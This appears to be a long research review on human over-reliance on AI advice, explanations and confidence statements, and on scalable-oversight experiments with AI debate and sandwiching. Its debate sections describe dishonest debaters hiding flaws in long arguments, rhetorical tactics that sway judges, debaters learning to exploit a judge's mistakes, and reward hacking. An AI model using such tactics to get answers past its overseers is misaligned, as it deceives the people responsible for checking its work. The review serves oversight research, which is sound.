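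In one experiment, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could catch the error by looking for a crossed wall, which takes much less effort than solving a large maze.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but reduced it on large ones (50 by 50). The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. In the second study, people who received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") over-relied more than those who saw it drawn, and no less than those who had no explanation.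 In a study of 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made errors as obvious as they could by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong answer. However, the group was very small, and the interface had in effect marked the error for them. If a real AI could mark its own mistakes this reliably, there would be little need for a person to review its answers.

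Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle. It can take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring.

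To support the claim, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 published experimental results. They judged that in 24 of them the explanation did not let people verify the answer. People and AI failed to reach complementary performance in 21 of these, and in the other three they reached it without explanations too. In the remaining five, the explanation did allow verification, and all showed complementary performance. Two of the 29 results come from research on scalable oversight. An early debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues is among the failures, and an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people questioned a language model is among the successes. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves when the studies' results were already public, and only five results were labelled as allowing verification.

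Explanations also vary in how much they let people verify. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, its argument is bad, but the exit it chose might still be the right one. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a valid route to one of them doesn't show that it is the nearest, and people would need to see the shortest route to each. Highlighted words in a film review show which phrases influenced the AI, but they can't prove that the reviewer liked the film. No explanation can verify a prediction that a particular defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

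On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument for it afterwards, and others can still check the argument. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help with other tasks, such as debugging a model or predicting how it will behave in new situations. Alignment researchers need explanations that serve both purposes, because they want to know whether an answer is right and what kind of system produced it.

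### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, brought together 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

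with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means that the combination did better by half a standard deviation.

| People with AI compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
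| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two would have done better still alone. Compared with the better of the two, people working with AI did worse in decision tasks, where they chose from a fixed set of options, and better in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 results and might be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks (p = 0.006). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention.

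How well people and AI performed together depended most on which was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People alone identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's own 73%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to override advice about it, and a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

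Someone who supervises an AI more capable than they are is in the same position as the people in the hotel review task. These results suggest that if they decide each case after seeing the AI's answer, they will usually make the output slightly worse on average. But average scores count every error equally, and a supervisor may still be worth having if they prevent a rare, disastrous error.

More capable AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, and people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers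 at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

Unlike the old analysis, the new one found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because if the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that merely raises acceptance will produce the same gain, as Bansal and colleagues had pointed out. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results against both comparisons. These are correlations across very different studies, and controlled experiments would have to confirm them.

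### When a language model writes the explanation

Older systems gave explanations as highlighted words or lists of factors, whereas a language model writes fluent prose in support of whatever answer it has given. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how such explanations affect fact-checking. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true, from a collection that people wrote to be hard to verify. The five conditions, with 16 people in each, included no help, passages from Wikipedia, and an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

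Overall, the explanations looked like a success. They raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did (73%), and people needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The results look different when separated by whether ChatGPT was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
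| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they do not seem to have become suspicious. Showing people ChatGPT-generated arguments both for and against the claim, a format close to the debates that oversight researchers study, removed most of this harm. But it also lowered accuracy by 14 points where ChatGPT's own verdict would have been right, because people now had to choose between two plausible arguments.

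The best format depends on how often the model is right. By these averages, the one-sided explanation does better than the two-sided one when the model is right more than 60% of the time, and better than the passages when it is right more than about 70% of the time. A company that improves its model and measures only average accuracy would therefore choose the one-sided explanation, even though people caught the fewest errors with it.

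When people did catch a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce over-reliance. Links to sources, by contrast, raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a source gives people something to check. Inconsistency is a less dependable safeguard because a more capable model will probably contradict itself less often, including when it is wrong.

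Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether the trace or the summary helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. High-school graduates saw eight questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. The study had five conditions, with 25 people in each.

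| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement. This does not support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. That conclusion better fits the argument for the answer, which made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, as in the study by Si and colleagues. But each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a fall from 54% to 47% could easily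 be chance.

People's impressions of helpfulness were unreliable here too. They found the traces helpful for understanding the AI in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for one-sided arguments that a different model wrote afterwards. When they found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time.

This work has taken up the earlier research, in the sense defined at the start. Palod and colleagues cite Bansal and Schemmer and, for the reasons those researchers gave, count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They did not ask people to find the faulty step in a trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds this as a measure, along with whether people understand how the steps depend on one another. These measures would show whether readers had followed the reasoning or only been impressed by it.

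### Confidence in words and numbers

An AI can also state how likely its answer is to be right, and people respond strongly to such statements. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". Expressions of doubt could therefore steer people away from errors if the model uses them mainly when it is wrong.

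Models can only partly indicate which of their answers to doubt. A model that attached the same 75% confidence to every answer could be perfectly calibrated, in the machine-learning sense, without indicating this at all. It would lack discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values would score about 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.0. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of the paper's examples, a model that withheld its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half of its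 right answers.

An AI's explanation may not convey how confident the model is in its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same models' answers. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Their confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Steyvers and colleagues then matched the explanations to the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested, though people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'. This is one of the more promising results in the field because the matched explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than only making them more cautious. Matching explanations to confidence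 can't help people catch errors that the model makes confidently.

### What the experiments leave out

Most attempts to improve reliance aim to make people trust an AI more or less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) offers a way to estimate how much of the problem this could solve. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from the ability to tell good recommendations from bad. It measures both by comparing people's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. Some of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest from following it in the wrong cases.

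At the rates Si and colleagues report, ChatGPT gave the right verdict on about 78 of every 100 claims. Fact-checkers who read its explanations accepted about 68 of the right verdicts and 14 of the wrong ones, which makes 82 acceptances and about 76 correct decisions. Someone who accepted the same number but rejected only wrong verdicts would have made 96 correct decisions. The fact-checkers thus lost four points by accepting slightly too often and about 20 by misjudging which verdicts to reject. Even a rational decision-maker might score below 96, since the evidence may not settle every claim. General warnings to trust ChatGPT less would have addressed only the four-point loss.

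Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance for a different reason. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, the person should follow the AI, yet under the usual definition this counts as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever party is more likely to be right, given what the person knows. This seems correct for an ordinary user, but someone whose job is to catch the AI's rare failures would end up approving everything if they followed this rule.

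No experiment described here tested failures this rare. The AI was wrong on 16% to 35% of items in the study by Bansal and colleagues, about a fifth to a quarter in the studies by Vasconcelos, Buçinca and Si, and half in Palod's. Research on baggage screening and mammograms suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors if only 1% of answers were wrong. The sessions were also short. Those in the studies by Bansal, Buçinca, Vasconcelos and Palod lasted 13 to 20 minutes, so they ended at about the point where complacency appeared in the flight simulations of the early 1990s. The high error rates and short sessions probably make human reviewers look better at catching errors than they would be at work.

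Other features of these studies may make explanations look worse. The participants were mostly crowdworkers with little at stake, and Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that 50 cents was enough to make people check more carefully. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other participants did. Professionals know more and have stronger reasons to be careful, but radiologists have still followed wrong suggestions.

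Experimental procedure also affects the results. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in several steps, typically giving their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Answering first already reduces over-reliance, so an intervention has less left to reduce. Among these experiments, attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

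Here too, people's questionnaire answers don't always match their behaviour. In the study of *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer to evidence from scientific papers, the 26 participants reported trusting the AI less than with an ordinary interface (d = 0.44). Their reliance on it did not change significantly, though a study this small could miss a moderate change. In Bansal and colleagues' beer review task, 70% of people who had adaptive explanations written by an expert called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

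The largest gap for alignment is that none of these researchers trained an AI to get its answers past the people judging them. Vasconcelos and Buçinca programmed their simulated AIs to fail in fixed ways, and the classifiers and language models in the other studies made mistakes that no one had planned. The closest they came was the LSAT task, in which a researcher wrote good arguments for wrong answers, and the explanations in that task did harm.

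## Human judges of AI debates

Training that rewards an AI for convincing people will favour convincing arguments, whether or not they are sound. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed countering this with a second AI. The two systems take turns making short statements for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The hope is that honest argument will usually win, because a false claim should be easier to refute than to defend.

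*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no further objection, so Bali wins. The judge hears nothing about the heat, the flight or the cost. But if the first AI is good at predicting which objections will succeed, it will have raised its best one, and the judge can infer that the others would have failed too.

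A short debate could settle a question whose full justification is too long to read. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes.

Whether debate works depends on the judge, because training rewards the debaters only for winning the verdict. Debaters therefore learn to use whatever persuades judges, which could be true arguments or jargon.

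### Are people good enough judges?

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued that AI safety researchers needed social scientists' help to find out how well people judge debates. Language models at the time could not sustain a debate, so the essay proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" suggested that debate amplifies the judge's initial ability. Debate could improve the verdicts of a biased judge who reconsiders when someone points out the bias, but a judge who welcomes anything that supports the bias could do worse than they would alone, because one of the debaters would supply that support. Debate may therefore work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and warn that the threshold could vary so much between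 questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

The essay lists seven questions for social scientists. Four are about the judges: how well people judge without training, whether researchers can identify good judges, whether the skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. The other three are about which questions people answer well, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and whether groups do better than individuals.

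Human-factors researchers already had partial answers for a related task. Skitka had found that a second crew member did not help people catch an automated aid's errors, and Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that training does not reliably prevent automation bias. The essay doesn't draw on this work. Its list of useful fields includes experimental psychology, economics, neuroscience and law, but not human factors. It mentions HCI as the source of the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person plays the part of a machine. None of its 58 references has a title about trust in automation.

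*AI safety needs social scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) asked whether people judge well instead of assuming that they do, so it would be too harsh to say that it overlooked the problem. It also drew on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which had shown that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and that they improve with practice, and it proposed a similar search for "superjudges". The essay announced that OpenAI planned to hire social scientists to work on such questions full time.

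### Arguments with hidden flaws

Later that year, a team at OpenAI ran debates about physics puzzles between people who understood them well, with judges who did not. In one puzzle, described by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in *Writeup* (2020), judges had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

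Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. Researchers then made debaters settle one narrow claim at a time, but dishonest debaters worded their claims ambiguously and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and show the judge any inconsistent answers. The copy does not know what has happened since. Researchers can copy an AI debater exactly, but with people they have to approximate this, for example by using teams of two who can't communicate.

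These rules did not solve another problem, which Barnes and Christiano call "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update* (2020). Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. An honest debater can use a standard test to prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find the factors, which is far harder than running the test. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains an error somewhere.

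Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But they were able to construct less obvious versions for all the physics puzzles they were studying. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports their answer, then repeats the process with other claims. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

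Spot checks are unlikely to catch a rare error in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A judge who could check every step would not need a debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite a few. Experts base many of their beliefs on experience and intuition, and they can't turn those beliefs into such arguments.

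This finding appears to be new. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer, and their examples concern whether a person can check the answer at all. In a debate, a person may be able to check any single step but not the whole argument. Theorists have since designed a protocol, prover-estimator debate, to avoid this problem in some cases, but *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists testing it on people as future work.

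### Debates about stories

Early experiments with larger groups of judges found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or wrong answer to a question, with quotations as evidence. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with access to the story but too little time to read it all. The crowdworkers were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw neither.

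*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added rebuttals because the writers in the earlier study had not responded to each other. It also gave judges five minutes and kept only the best 16 of 32. When there was little reward for abstaining, judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals. None of these differences was significant.

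Parrish and colleagues drew on earlier research on explanations. They cited Bansal's observation that explanations had seemed to help only when the AI outperformed its users, and they chose questions that people could answer, but not in the time available. They also collected arguments for both sides in response to an HCI study in which users wanted to know why a system had rejected the other answers.

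*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reported better results when only the debaters, recruited from New York University's debate team, could read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The human debaters were more skilled than the AI debaters of the time, and with them judges were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies than they were with AI. If more persuasive AI has the same effect, debate will become more useful as models improve, and relying on a single adviser will become more dangerous.

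*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters, again with a text hidden from the judge. Human judges benefited substantially, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

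The models in these experiments are now old, but the larger limitation is that the debaters knew more than the judge because they had read a text and could quote it. An AI that understands physics better than its judge may have no passage to quote. Quotations without arguments had already helped the crowdworkers in the 2022 experiment, so some of the benefit may come from the evidence debaters provide rather than from their arguments.

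### An adviser who is wrong half the time

In consultancy, researchers usually decide at random whether the adviser argues for the right answer. If p is the chance that the adviser is right, a the judge's accuracy when that happens, and b their accuracy when the adviser is wrong, then

judge's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and the experiments set p at 0.5. An ordinary AI assistant chooses its own answer and is right much more often than that on many tasks, and this can reverse the comparison with debate.

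In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, which format works better depends on how often ChatGPT is right. Based on the accuracy rates they report, if ChatGPT had been right half the time, people would have judged 64.5% of claims correctly with the two-sided format and 61% with ChatGPT's one-sided explanation. At ChatGPT's actual rate of 78%, the figures are about 69% and 76%. This calculation assumes that people would read the explanations the same way at both rates, although they might trust ChatGPT less if they knew it was wrong half the time.

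Carro and colleagues describe consultancy as a simulation of RLHF, which may teach a model to persuade people regardless of the truth. Randomly assigning the adviser's side suits this purpose because it represents the case in which the adviser's choice of answer gives the judge no information. Experiments that favour debate over consultancy show that debate is safer than such an adviser, but not whether it is better than an assistant that gives its own best answer.

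Debate also differs from consultancy in two ways. The judge hears both sides, and the sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated the two differences with a "double consultancy", in which the judge sees an adviser for each side but the advisers do not respond to each other. The judge was a language model.

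| What the judge saw | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate advisers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for almost all of the gain on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This result would need to be repeated with human judges, but it suggests that much of debate's advantage comes from showing people the case for each answer, which HCI researchers have also tested.

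### Judges with prior beliefs and biases

Judges of real disputes usually have opinions already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate after debates, and people with mainstream views benefited more. When people with mainstream views began and ended with the wrong answer, consultancy raised their confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%.

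Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate condition, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate result is weaker than it looks. The group started below 50%, so accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had only confused people into guessing at random. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and for a group of that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%). Other participants, who read a debate before discussing it in a group, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Their final score is above chance, but the rise is not significant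 after correction for multiple tests. A third set, who would go on to discuss the debate with two AI systems, improved only from 50.5% to 54.3%. Accuracy rose in all three sets of participants, but the benefit is probably modest.

Two other results are relevant to Irving and Askell's questions. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, whereas letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts, so a designer could discard the least confident verdicts and train on the rest.

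*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could win debates regardless of the truth. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Across all four tactics, verdicts moved towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

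Only 30% of judges could identify the side that had used the tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the tactic may therefore protect judges, though those who already disbelieved a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. A typical attempt at manipulation probably works less well than those in the experiment, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges.

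Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The two groups were similar in size, so overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers made the cases hard by choosing innocent suspects whom readers often suspected. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the 22-point gap.

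By late 2026, several experiments had found that people judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Across experiments, judges' accuracy in debates ranged from 84% when debaters could draw on a hidden text to about 50% on the detective stories. None reached the 90% that Barnes and colleagues considered necessary.

### What debate adds to two-sided explanations

In HCI experiments such as those by Si and Palod, people who see arguments for both sides tend to over-rely on the AI less than people who see only one side, but under-rely more. Debate experiments, as usually scored, cannot show this trade-off. Neither side's answer is the AI's recommendation, so judges have no correct advice to reject, and researchers report only how often the verdict was right. The human experiments described here also did not compare debate with an assistant that gives its own best answer, a comparison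 that would reveal any under-reliance. The debate papers draw little on this part of HCI. Parrish and colleagues used research on explanations, but Liu and colleagues cite nothing with a title about trust in automation, and Carro and colleagues draw mainly on studies of group judgement and confirmation bias.

Debate researchers have added a theory of which arguments can win, including the hidden-flaw problem, and a way to train the AI systems that write the arguments. The explanations in the HCI experiments stayed the same whatever people decided, but in debate training each verdict changes how the debaters argue next time. Both debaters can therefore learn to exploit a judge's bias that gives one side an advantage of a few percentage points.

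So far, researchers have mostly studied this training with AI judges. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. In another experiment, by Wells and colleagues, a weaker AI judge helped debaters improve at mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used AI judges and found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers.

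None of the human experiments described here trained AI debaters on people's verdicts. Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use rhetorical tactics, so their results do not show whether models would learn such tactics in training. To test Irving and Askell's threshold directly, researchers would have to train debaters on human verdicts and see whether the honest side won more often or less often as training went on.

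## People questioning a model that knows more than they do

Debate needs two AIs and a set of rules. A simpler method is to let people question one model until they are satisfied with its answer. To test whether this works, researchers need a task on which the model outperforms the people questioning it, and a way to check afterwards which answers were right.

Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and named it "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of medical text, good and bad, and people without medical training would have to get only the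 good advice from it.

The non-experts stand in for people in a future where the model is better than everyone and nobody can grade its work. Cotra was unsure what to do then, but expected techniques that had worked in several fields to have a good chance of still working. One commenter was less hopeful, writing that business owners who know little law have depended on lawyers for centuries, but an owner who also knows contract law still usually gets the better contract.

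### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the proposal, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, and reported it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used two sets of four-option questions. One came from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. The other, QuALITY, consists of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, so even capable readers were in the position of non-experts.

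Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model and another 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and reset the conversation, which helped because its later answers tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes. They learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor of a more capable model would not be able to do.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
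|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures leave out one person from each task. Without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the story questions. Both outperformed the model, so they were not the non-experts the test required. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping them made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

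The people who remained seemed to have learned how to question the model. They came to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether the replies were consistent. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

Bowman and colleagues found the results encouraging because people who could talk with the model did much better than either people or the model alone. They expected more elaborate methods, such as debate, to do better still, but did not think conversation alone would be enough to supervise much more capable systems. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and when their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

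### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Those who sent more than one message were right less often (p = .042). A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger difference, with an average of 3.6 messages when participants were right and 5.8 when they were wrong.

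Asking more questions did not necessarily do harm, since people probably ask more about harder problems. But the pattern suggests that the gain may have come not from the questioning but from participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

That strategy can beat both parties without anyone checking anything. Let k be the share of answers that a person knows and m the share that the model gets right. If the person guesses the rest of the time when working alone, then on four-option questions

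person alone = k + (1 − k) / 4

person with the model = k + (1 − k) × m

People working alone scored 57.2% on the exam questions, the score expected of someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. The model also scored 57.2%. Out of 100 questions, a person who used the model's answer only when they didn't know their own would get 43 right from memory. The model would get 57.2% of the other 57 right, adding about 33 for a total of 76. Participants who had the model's help scored 75.4%.

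The match is that close partly by luck. The calculation assumes that people always recognise what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the ones they can. On the story questions, the calculation predicts only 72%, about five points below the actual score. People could check the model by looking up quotations, which may explain the difference. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions.

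The strategy also helps less as models improve. The person raises accuracy by the share of questions that they know and the model gets wrong. If the two are independent, this is k × (1 − m), where k is the share the person knows and m is the share the model gets right. For the exam questions, the gain is 18 percentage points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same person would add two points, and they would add none on subjects they knew nothing about.

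### Questions outside people's knowledge

For a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online, and each answered four two-option questions, one per subject. For each question, participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again, which took about seven minutes. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always, and passed on the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in 2022.

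People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). They would have done better to copy the model's direct answers, which were right 75% of the time.

The four-point loss is the net result of larger gains and losses. In the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, participants reached the right answer 72 times. In the 576 cases where the model was right, they failed to settle on its answer about 100 times.

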